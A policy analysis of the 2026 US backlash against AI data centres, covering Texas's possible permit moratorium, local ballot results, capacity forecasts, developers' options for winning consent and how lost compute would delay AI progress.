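| 19 January 2027 | Hinojosa takes office |
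| 31 May 2027 | The regular legislative session ends |
| 1 September 2027 | New laws normally take effect |

Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency. She can nominate new commissioners only as seats fall vacant, and the state senate has to confirm them, so she will begin with commissioners Abbott appointed.

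Before the election, Hinojosa told a local broadcaster that her moratorium would cover "any new permits". Developers therefore have about nine weeks, from 16 November to 19 January, to get approvals that the moratorium might not affect. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen, quoted by Mesa, expect the rush for approvals to harden Democrats' demands and make an early deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely.

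If she imposed a pause on 19 January, it would last a little over four months if she ended it with the session, or more than seven if she waited for new laws to take effect in September. Texas can bring a law into force immediately, but only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it. The repeal of the sales tax exemption might get that in the senate, where 23 of the 31 members support it, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. A full set of rules on water, electricity and siting would be harder to agree on.

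Since winning, Hinojosa has sounded more open to compromise. She told CNN that she does not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", and she has said she looks forward to working with Musk if Texans benefit. She may settle for concessions from developers instead of a long pause.

### What voters decided on 3 November

Voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted to add restrictions on large data centres to their charters, which are in effect local constitutions, several with more than 70% of the vote. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its charter. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

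The score of 40 to one overstates how one-sided national opinion is. Such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, and a town that wants a data centre has little reason to hold a vote. But a council will take notice when a neighbouring town bans data centres with 70% of the vote, even if the two towns differ.

In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, residents went further and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Recalling officials does not by itself cancel what they approved, but officials in other towns can now see that they might lose their seats over a yes vote. Developers may find the fear of recall harder to overcome than a zoning rule.

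The result in Georgia could have a larger effect on the power supply. An elected five-member commission regulates the state's main electricity company, including its prices and its plans for new power stations. Democrats took two seats from Republicans in 2025, after campaigns about rising bills, and a third in November, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. If the commission makes data centres pay more of the cost of new power stations, or approves fewer power stations, it will slow data centre projects even in towns that never objected to them.

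Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three winners' platforms included hard-line positions on data centres. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned for a statewide pause. Two days after the election, with votes still to count, candidates who wanted moratoriums looked likely to win in Kansas and Alaska.

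### Did data centres decide the elections?

In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Asked how much AI and data centres had influenced their choice of congressional candidate, 56% called the issue a major factor or even a crucial one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took such answers to mean that data centres were a top issue for most voters.

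The NBC question supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about losing a job to AI could say yes without caring about data centres. Voters could call several things a major factor, as most people do when a pollster offers a list. Someone who had always intended to vote Democratic could also truthfully say that data centres mattered. An issue affects a result only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote, and the question measured neither.

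Voters had many other reasons to turn against the governing party. Ruddock lists the price of groceries and petrol, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. As an election issue, data centres were also hard to separate from the cost of living, because many candidates blamed them for higher electricity bills.

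Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. It found that boosters made up 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election, and two of the five defeated Republican senators. But most Republicans favour data centres. On a scale from one to five, with five the most favourable, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. When Republicans lose seats, most of the losers will therefore be boosters, whatever the reason for the losses. The results would be evidence that supporting AI hurt candidates only if boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts.

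Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to an unexpected Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district. The result in a single district isn't enough to separate the effect of data centres from other causes. Comparing precincts, as Stokes did in Ontario, could isolate that effect, though it would miss voters who object to data centres they don't live near.

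Politicians don't need such a study to change their behaviour. A governor who believes Abbott lost because of data centres will treat them cautiously, even if Abbott would have lost anyway. Barkin and colleagues found that, of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important states, nine wanted a pause on construction and the other 11 wanted conditions. The two parties split in about the same way, so a later change of governor may not undo the result.

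### What the industry's money achieved

The AI industry spent heavily to prevent this outcome, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. It spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and an affiliate called Build American AI focused on Ohio. Ruddock and Chow both conclude that the spending achieved little.

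In South Carolina, Senator Darlene Graham received $4.5 million in AI money, more than any other candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline" and won. The money probably helped Graham a little, but it also supported the message of Andrews's advertisements.

Musk spent far more, about $224 million on Texas politics. Of that, $212 million supported Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Paxton lost to James Talarico, who wants to end the tax exemption for data centres. Musk has many political aims, so counting the whole sum as spending on AI would be misleading.

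The money may still have had some effect despite these defeats. Donors send it to close races, and some of their candidates might otherwise have lost by more. Money can also influence people after they take office, or persuade politicians who were not on the ballot to stay quiet. But the industry offered a high price for public consent and could not get it. By the tests for a binding constraint, this suggests that voters, like some councils, were rationing consent.

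### How much capacity is exposed?

Forecasters agree that the election came too late to have much effect on the data center capacity opening in 2027. Just before the vote, Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 gigawatts to open that year in the 20 states with the most, with about three-quarters already under construction. Goldman Sachs had concluded in October that political opposition would have little effect in the short term. According to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈？*, 2026), the bank raised its forecast of American capacity at the end of 2026 by five gigawatts to 64, and lowered its forecast for the end of 2027 by five to 90. These changes reduced the growth it implied for 2027 from 36 gigawatts to 26, but lowered its forecast of total capacity at the end of that year by only about 5%.

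A project can still be at risk after construction begins. Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4-gigawatt site in Texas meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic, was already being built when Abbott lost. It was designed to generate its own power, and on 22 September, the day after Abbott's order, regulators had sent it only a preliminary approval. A developer in that position can put up the buildings and still lack permission to run the turbines.

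For 2028 the forecasts vary more, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Barkin and colleagues, before the vote | 5.7 to about 30 GW, of 62.2 GW due in 2028 | Capacity in states whose next governor would want a pause |
| Goldman Sachs, after the vote | About 45% of planned capacity | Capacity in states likely to restrict data centres |
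| *The National*, after the vote | 37% of planned capacity | Capacity in states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans |

The 37% figure comes from *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Goldman's figure, which Stanciuc reports, is probably higher because it also covers states that did not change hands, such as New York, which already had a Democratic governor and a moratorium. All three figures include everything planned in a state, even projects that already have their permits, so they are not forecasts of how much capacity will be lost.

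The low figure in Barkin and colleagues' range assumes the less restrictive candidate won everywhere. It is above zero mainly because both candidates in Ohio and both in Oregon wanted a pause. The high figure assumes a candidate who wanted a pause won wherever one ran. The actual result was close to the top of the range. Texas should account for about 18 of the 62.2 gigawatts, so adding it to the 5.7 gives about 24 gigawatts before counting Georgia.

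How much of this is delayed depends on how long the pauses last and which permits each project still needs. Suppose Texas's 18 gigawatts were due to open evenly through 2028, at 1.5 gigawatts a month. If a pause from January to May delayed half of that capacity by its full length, about three gigawatts would move into 2029, or 5% of the national total for 2028. If a pause until September delayed all of it, 11 gigawatts would move, or 18%. The first case seems closer to what a governor who wants to reassure business would do. In both cases the capacity would still open, but late, unless the developers abandoned their projects.

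Even a delay of 11 gigawatts might be hard to see in the national figures. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports that three weeks after the election, Goldman still thought 52 gigawatts could open in 2028, but warned that new policies could slow growth. That is ten gigawatts less than Barkin and colleagues had forecast before the vote. Two well-informed forecasts for 2028 therefore differ by almost as much capacity as the worst of these Texas cases would delay.

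### The lag between a vote and lost capacity

Texans voted in November 2026, and their new governor takes office in January 2027. A pause would first affect projects that need a permit that spring, most of which would open in 2028 or later. Any resulting reduction in the supply of computing power would start to appear in national totals more than a year after the election, so 2027 may well be a record year for new data centres even if the opposition has already won.

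The same lag applies when a state lifts a pause. If the pause ends in 2028, the projects it held up may not open until 2029 or 2030. The lag also explains how Barkin and colleagues could dismiss the local bans in September and then, by 1 November, call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. Their view of 2027 had hardly changed; they were concerned about projects that had not yet started construction.

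### Pauses and conditions

A pause affects developers very differently from a strict set of conditions, though the two can sound similar in a campaign speech. A pause blocks any project that needs a permit, however much the developer is willing to spend, while conditions let the developer build after paying for a grid upgrade, changing the cooling system or reaching an agreement with the community. Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about candidates who want only conditions, and point out that some conditions were coming anyway. For example, Amazon Web Services and Google had begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that keep local officials from telling residents who is behind a project.

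Developers would usually rather pay than accept a delay, as the earlier example of a $10 billion data centre shows. A $1 billion concession cost the developer three months' income, while a seven-month pause would cost more than twice as much and bring the town nothing.

However, conditions can turn into a pause. Hinojosa wants laws that would require licensed union labour, ban non-disclosure agreements, end subsidies, make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water, and give communities a say in where data centres go. Developers can meet most of these demands with money. But if licensed electricians are scarce, requiring them limits how fast anyone can build. And if a community's say includes a right to refuse, the law creates a new veto point in every county in Texas.

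## Can developers build around opposition, or win consent?

A developer that meets opposition can look for a place, a power source or a level of government that its opponents don't control. It can also try to change their minds with money, information or a say in the project. How much either approach is worth depends on what the developer would lose by waiting.

### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated that loss. Its financial model covers the 12-year life of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries, including chips, construction, electricity, taxes and revenue. In the United States, such a data centre is worth about $10 billion to its owner. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose in different circumstances.

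| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Paying twice as much for electricity | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Paying twice as much for gas turbines | $168 million |

On these figures, a company should pay double for its electricity if that lets it open a year sooner. A year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that because it still earns most of the money later and usually buys the chips last, unlike the owner in the earlier comparison with a power station.

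Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private, and 100 megawatts is small compared with the biggest new sites. They are more confident in the order of the items than in the exact amounts.

### Friendlier states

A developer that moves to another state still needs zoning approval, environmental permits and electricity, but it deals with officials who want the project and may decide faster. In the Carnegie model, saving six months is worth slightly more than a typical package of state tax breaks, so a state that decides quickly can attract data centres without subsidising them.

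Moving also takes time. The developer has to find land again and join another queue for power, which can last up to seven years in Northern Virginia and about three in California. Companies therefore concentrate in the few states with spare electricity. Barkin and colleagues expect 13 states to supply 43.5 of the 62.2 gigawatts due in 2028. Virginia, an established centre of the industry, is not among them.

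This crowding can erode the local support that attracted developers. Texas courted data centres for a decade before rural voters turned against them. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro removed AI data centres from a programme that speeds up reviews of major projects, according to *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms* (Drapeau, 2026). He also required local approval and enforceable commitments on power and water.

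### Gas plants on site

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a gas plant beside the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can bring the opening forward by a year or more, even though the equipment takes one to two years to obtain. The electricity usually costs more than grid power, and the owner needs spare generators or batteries in case a turbine fails. But even if turbines doubled in price, the extra cost would be less than the loss from a three-month delay. Supply is a bigger problem than cost. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, and few contractors have experience of running a gigawatt site without the grid.

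The developer also needs an air permit and usually a pipeline, and opponents can fight both. Texas's permit freeze held up on-site plants because they need air permits, and the pipeline became the main obstacle for Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

Gas power also creates opponents. In a poll by Climate Power (2026), opponents of data centres running on fossil fuels outnumbered supporters by 16 percentage points. When the question specified clean energy, supporters led by 25 points. The group campaigns for clean energy, so it has an interest in that result, and its question did not mention cost. But in Memphis, Tennessee, residents and the civil rights organisation NAACP organised against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after it ran gas turbines at its data centre without first getting permits. Solar panels and batteries might provoke less anger, though they need far more land.

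### Federal land and preemption

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, so a county board cannot stop such a project by refusing to rezone the site. The company leasing the land still needs a federal environmental review, power lines that cross other people's property, and usually state air and water permits. The University of Michigan is also largely exempt from local zoning, but the Ypsilanti utilities authority could still refuse water to its data centre.

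Preemption could remove more of these veto points. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local governments from rejecting a phone mast because of radio emissions that meet federal standards, although they keep most of their other zoning powers. Congress has passed nothing similar for data centres, and even the Trump administration has been cautious. In December 2025 the president ordered officials to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

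A lawsuit can also help a developer get around opposition in a single town. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) reports that four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against the data centre planned there for OpenAI and Oracle, but the township settled after the developer sued.

Overriding local government costs a developer little money, but it is the workaround most likely to increase opposition. Ontario's government got wind turbines built by overriding local councils, but then lost votes and froze the policy. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a company might finish one before voters reacted, but it couldn't count on building this way for a decade. Americans also seem to dislike being forced to accept a project more than they dislike the construction itself. America's New Majority Project's *Building Consensus*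 reports that 84% of voters would be more likely to support a power plant if it came with discounts on their bills, but that voters reject eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of land.

### Building abroad

The Carnegie model is most useful for judging whether companies would leave the United States. It puts the time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first in value, about 3.5% ahead of the United States in second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

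A year of extra delay would therefore be enough to make several other countries more profitable places to build. But the model counts time only from when a project has its main permits and a plan for power, so it leaves out most of the period when residents fight it, both in America and abroad. That period can be long. The American company Colt took six years to start running a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai after buying the land.

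The ranking also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, whose effects Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested separately. If a short war delayed construction by six months and raised insurance and shipping costs, a data centre in the Emirates would be worth 1.7% less than an American one. A long war would make it worth 7.8% less and put it in sixth place. A company building in the Emirates also needs American permission to export the most advanced chips there, so American politics can still affect its plans.

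Other countries have much less room than the United States, which had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025. Anthropic reportedly wants a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Australia by the end of 2027, according to Control Risks (2026), a security consultancy, but the whole country has about 1.5 gigawatts in operation. Protesters have already challenged projects in Malaysia, Britain and Australia, although ITIF reports that an international survey found substantially more support for data centres in other countries than in the United States. Building abroad may relieve pressure on American towns, but it can start the same dispute elsewhere and raises separate questions about safety and security.

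The threat that developers will move abroad doesn't seem to sway American voters either. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a Washington policy group, 48% wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centres went overseas. Another 28% preferred to make it easier to build at home.

### Why payment can backfire

A company that stays can offer residents compensation. The best-known evidence against this approach comes from the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, which the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the waste, and 50.8% said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that the state would pay each resident a yearly sum, and only 24.6% said yes.

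These results come from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), as reported in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In the first survey, offers went as high as $8,700 a person, but their size made no difference. A second survey of 206 people found a drop from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this by arguing that money "crowds out" public spirit, so a modest payment can win less support than no payment. Suppose a resident thinks the site would do her $8,000 of harm, but puts a value of $10,000 on doing her civic duty by accepting it. She says yes. If the government offers her $5,000, she may start to see the question as a business deal and stop feeling the duty. She then compares $5,000 with $8,000 and says no.

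People may also see an offer of money as a bribe, as *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) found in the Swiss case. A large offer may make them think the danger is worse than officials admit, though the Swiss interviews gave little support for this.

The Swiss figures come from small surveys about a hypothetical payment, but American research on nuclear waste is consistent with them. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that tax rebates did not significantly reduce opposition. Acceptance depended more on how risky people thought the repository would be for future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely.

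Later work suggests that the form of payment matters. Mansfield, Van Houtven and Huber argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002) that people prefer public goods, such as parks or schools, to cash as compensation for a shared harm. Public goods look less like a bribe than cash does. Frey and colleagues thought payment could eventually win over a host community, even if the first offer reduced support. But the host community's support may not be enough. Voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected the waste project in 1995 and again in 2002.

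The crowding-out effect may be weaker for data centres. People can see taking a share of the nation's nuclear waste as a duty, but few feel a duty to host a data centre for Meta, so there is less sense of duty for an offer of money to destroy.

### Towns that could say no

Finland and Sweden found willing hosts for nuclear waste by letting communities refuse it. Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto. In January 2000, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept the country's repository, and parliament approved it the following year.

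Sweden arrived at this approach after its nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes in the 1980s without local consent and met protests. In 1992 SKB asked for volunteers instead. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, let it carry out studies, then voted in referendums in 1995 and 1997 against going further. SKB left both and turned to places that already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. A national fund paid for the municipality to hire its own experts. Östhammar's council approved the repository in 2020, and the government approved it in 2022.

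The waste industry offered local communities money in both countries. In Finland, the waste company rented a manor house from Eurajoki, which helped the municipality pay for a new home for elderly people. In Sweden, the industry promised the two finalists up to 2 billion kronor in local investment, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository, which made the money hard to call a bribe. *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) argues that taking part in referendums tends to strengthen civic virtue, whereas payment weakens it. This would help explain why payment did less harm where people could also refuse.

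The Nordic cases are not a fair test of the veto by itself, because both host communities already lived with reactors and depended on them for jobs. A veto can also leave a country with no site, as when Cumbria's county council ended Britain's search there in 2013. Sweden took 30 years to get from its call for volunteers to government approval, while an AI company may lose hundreds of millions of dollars by waiting one year.

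AI companies have an easier task in one respect, because a data centre can be built in more places than a nuclear waste repository. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so if one in 20 volunteered, developers could choose from over 150, though some would lack enough electricity. However, a county's offer has to reflect what its residents want. Amazon invited cities to compete for its second headquarters in 2017 and received 238 bids. It picked New York as one of two winners, then abandoned that site in February 2019 after residents and local politicians objected to the subsidies that the governor and mayor had offered.

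### What AI companies offer

By 2026 the companies were making offers that would have been unusual two years earlier. Each answers a different complaint.

| Offer | Complaint it answers | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for grid upgrades | Households pay for new power lines | Higher demand can still raise electricity prices |
| Bill credits or household grants | Neighbours bear the burden and gain nothing | Noise, water use and the change to the area |
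| Ending non-disclosure agreements | Officials negotiate in secret | Residents may still have no power to refuse |
| Community benefit agreements | Nobody can enforce a developer's promises | Small towns bargain from a weak position |
| A public wealth fund | The gains from AI go to a few companies | Only the government can create one |

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. Utilities build new lines and substations, then spread the cost over all their customers. The University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center says customers in seven states are covering $4.4 billion of such upgrades from 2022 to 2024. Extra demand also pushes up the market price of electricity. A company can pay the invoice for a substation, but no invoice shows how much its demand raised the market price. If data centres added a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for five million households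 that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, each household would pay only $20 more a year, or $100 million in total. Experts could dispute every part of that estimate.

In January 2026, Microsoft promised to ask regulators to charge it enough to cover the electricity costs its data centres create. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to expect the public to pay these costs. The company also promised to put back more water than it uses, train local workers and publish water figures for each region. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Microsoft would keep these promises.

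In February, Anthropic went further on electricity, promising to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. It also promised to estimate and cover the data centres' effect on market prices until new power stations match their demand. For capacity it leases in existing data centres, it said only that it was exploring what to do. This is a large gap, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Fast Company called the plan short on details in the headline of *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026).

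In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which commits them to supply or buy new power for their data centres and pay its full cost. According to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*, 55 utilities, 28 developers and 23 Republican governors joined later. The pledge isn't binding. The Rainey Center found that 15% of voters thought a voluntary commitment was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

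Ohio has a binding version, in which the utility AEP Ohio makes large data centres commit money before it reserves power for them. Drapeau reports that developers first asked for more than 30,000 megawatts. Their requests fell to about 13,000 once they had to pay for a study, and they signed contracts for 5,642. The contracts therefore protect households from paying for power stations that speculative projects would never use.

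Some developers offer residents money directly. The developer of Project Hazelnut, a 15-building campus in Pennsylvania, promised $10,000 to every eligible household in Hazle Township when its first building is ready to open. The Times Leader, a local newspaper, put the whole package at $165 million, which is less than the Carnegie model's estimated cost of a three-month delay to a single 100-megawatt data centre. The newspaper said it was still unclear whether the township would approve the project.

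GeekWire reported that Microsoft also stopped signing non-disclosure agreements with local governments in March 2026, saying that openness would strengthen public trust. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that local critics in Wisconsin welcomed the decision but stayed sceptical. It pointed out that local governments had signed these agreements too.

Community benefit agreements go beyond pledges because residents can enforce them, but they are rare or hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, describes its search for them in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* and warns that the tax breaks some data centres receive could outweigh what the community gets. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the London-based Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that companies often consult residents to gather information without giving them any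 power over the outcome.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that the government tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and share the proceeds among all adults. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Such a fund would reach people who will never live near a data centre, but OpenAI can't set one up by itself. No study has measured whether the proposal changed anyone's mind.

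### Do the offers change minds?

Many people say they would accept a data centre on better terms. thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) reports a survey by Octopus Energy's research arm, which found that only 22% of the public supported the usual arrangement, in which a data centre simply joins the grid as a large customer. T&D World's *Utilities Can Help Close the Public Knowledge Gap on Data Centers* reports that 54% of respondents said their support would grow if they were guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise. The Rainey Center found that net support rose by 31 points after voters learned that modern data centres recycle water.

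These figures probably overstate what a developer could achieve. Pollsters describe the benefits and ask for an opinion immediately, before any opponent can dispute them. Respondents also have to believe the promise. In a survey by Drapeau's firm and a polling company, three in four voters either chose "none" or could not name a company they would trust to run a data centre responsibly.

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked people what one-time tax rebate would win their support for a local data centre. The median answer among the 2,642 respondents who did not support one was $10,000. If everyone acted on their answer, a rebate of that size would raise support from under 20% to nearly 60%. It would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. Scaling up the Carnegie estimate suggests that a delay of about 16 days would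 cost the owner of a one-gigawatt campus the same amount.

This result does not necessarily contradict the Swiss one, because the two studies measured different things. In Switzerland, the offer of money lost the support of people who would have accepted the waste for nothing. The Virginia survey asked about payment only when respondents did not already support a data centre, so it could not detect supporters who might take offence at an offer. Money may never win over the 22% who would accept only more than $1 million. Households earning over $150,000 a year wanted a median of $50,000, and wealthier residents are often best able to organise.

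The few real cases are less encouraging. Just before the groundbreaking in Saline Township, the companies behind the project offered the neighbouring city of Saline $10 million to help renovate its recreation centre. Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the gift was not "game-changing" for people's feelings about the project. The same article describes how Google's attempt to win support in Osage County, Oklahoma, backfired. Both cases resemble the Swiss offer more than the Nordic ones, and in Saline the money came after the decision. Tract did better near Phoenix when it talked to the authorities before announcing its second project, but one success isn't enough to separate the effect of those talks from that of a better site.

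### Opponents with no data centre nearby

All these local offers are limited because few opponents know of a data centre near their home, and many seem to be judging the whole AI industry, as Milltown's poll and the National Security Institute's experiment suggested. Paying for a distant substation is unlikely to win over someone who fears that AI will take her children's jobs.

A poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 supports this view. In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), 57% would keep out a local data centre described as having no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. AI rules would not reduce the building's noise or water use, so many respondents must have been reacting to what happens inside it. The institute favours stronger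 AI rules, and the phrase "no rules" makes any project sound worse. Still, the result suggests that even objections to AI itself can be negotiable, though more with legislators than with the developer.

There is also evidence that local terms matter. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 14% of the opponents Gallup questioned gave general negative views of AI as a reason, far fewer than mentioned local resources. Some people may offer practical reasons for a deeper dislike, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them do. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey described by the Salata Institute, concluded that Americans judge data centres like other big industrial projects, as a mix of benefits and burdens. In that survey, expected effects on quality of life mattered far more than electricity prices. If so, the industry's most prominent promises, which are about bills, do not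 address the most important complaint.

Harvard's survey dates from November 2025 and Virginia's experiment from 2026, so each conclusion may have been right at the time. Opposition rose steeply between the two studies, although opinion of AI hardly changed. Whatever caused that rise might also be able to reduce opposition.

A developer needs a majority on one council, not the agreement of the whole country. Residents who can see a new school and lower taxes may support a data centre while still disliking AI. Giving residents real control over the terms could help more. A bill in the New York State Senate would take a small step in that direction by letting residents of a host community choose between discounts on their electricity bills and equipment such as home energy systems.

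Local deals stop working when the decision moves to the state, because developers would have to win over far more people. Paying $10,000 to each of Texas's 31 million people would cost $310 billion, about a third of the price of the 18 gigawatts planned there for 2028. If developers paid out 1% of that price instead, each Texan would get about $290. A visible payment can create loyal supporters. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it meet fierce resistance, but the state has fewer than a million people to pay.

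### What the evidence favours

Developers can often build around opposition to data centres due in the next two years. A company that already has its permits can keep building, and one that has already ordered turbines may save a year. These advantages shrink as states start to control air permits as well as grid connections. Moving abroad makes sense for some projects, but no other country could quickly replace the American build-out.

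For later projects, the evidence favours asking for consent before choosing a final site and leaving if the answer is no. The Nordic experience, the research on trust, the demand for binding rules and the economics of delay all support this approach. Phillips-Robins and colleagues and Drapeau each propose that governments offer faster decisions to developers that meet strict conditions. By the Carnegie estimate, saving six months on a one-gigawatt campus is worth roughly $3.5 billion, which leaves a great deal to share with nearby residents. But if the faster process excludes residents, it will revive the complaint that better terms were supposed to address.

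A binding agreement with a town seems a much better way to win consent than offering gifts after the decision or taking away the town's right to refuse. This judgement is based on polls, experience with nuclear waste and a few individual projects, since nobody has compared approval rates for similar data centres with and without a binding agreement. Local agreements will do little to satisfy people who object to AI itself. Developers would need to accept enforceable rules on AI to have much chance of winning them over.

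## How much would a slower build-out delay advanced AI?

AI companies add compute so quickly that even a large one-off loss would set them back by only a few months, but a lasting fall in the rate of growth could delay them by years. Researchers disagree about how much either setback would slow progress in AI capabilities, because companies also improve their software, and AI now does some of that work.

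### From lost capacity to lost time

Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every D months. Opponents then remove a share s of it once, and growth continues at the old rate. The industry is left with 1 − s of the compute it had, so it must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to get back to the same level. That takes

delay = D × log₂(1/(1 − s)),

where log₂ counts the doublings. Losing half of all compute costs exactly one doubling. If compute doubles every ten months and opponents remove a quarter of it, the remaining three-quarters must grow by a third. This takes 0.415 doublings, or about four months. Anything that depends only on compute then arrives four months late, but the delay doesn't get any longer.

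According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The single-site record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Neither record measures the world's total AI computing capacity. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate as the quarterly additions, so nine months is a better estimate of its doubling time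 in 2028.

The forecasts of how much capacity state governments might hold up in 2028 cover only one year's new American data centres. If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the year-end total. About 72% of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The table uses these shares and a nine-month doubling time.

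| Share of America's 2028 additions lost | Delay to American compute | Delay to world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days | 9 days |
| 18% | 1.5 months | 1 month |
| 45% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 7 months |

The 5% and 18% rows match the milder and harsher pauses in Texas worked out earlier. Those pauses would only postpone the data centres, so even these small delays would shrink once they opened. The 45% row assumes that every state Goldman Sachs thought likely to restrict data centres permanently blocks all its planned capacity, which is much more than any governor has proposed. The bottom row checks the method, since losing a full year's construction should cause a year's delay.

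Using Emberson's faster growth rate barely changes the results. Each year's additions are then a larger share of the total, but the industry also makes up for lost additions sooner. The 45% loss would delay American compute by 3.8 months instead of 4.1.

### When growth itself slows

A lasting slowdown causes a delay that keeps growing. If the doubling time for compute rises from nine months to twelve and stays there, every level of compute takes a third longer to reach. A level due in one year arrives four months late, one due in three years arrives a year late, and one due in six years arrives two years late. After about a year, this modest slowdown has caused a longer delay than losing a quarter of all compute at once.

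A pause of a few months doesn't have this effect, even in Texas. Opposition would cause a lasting slowdown only if it kept reducing what companies could add each year, for instance because more states refused permits or nobody could get a transmission line approved.

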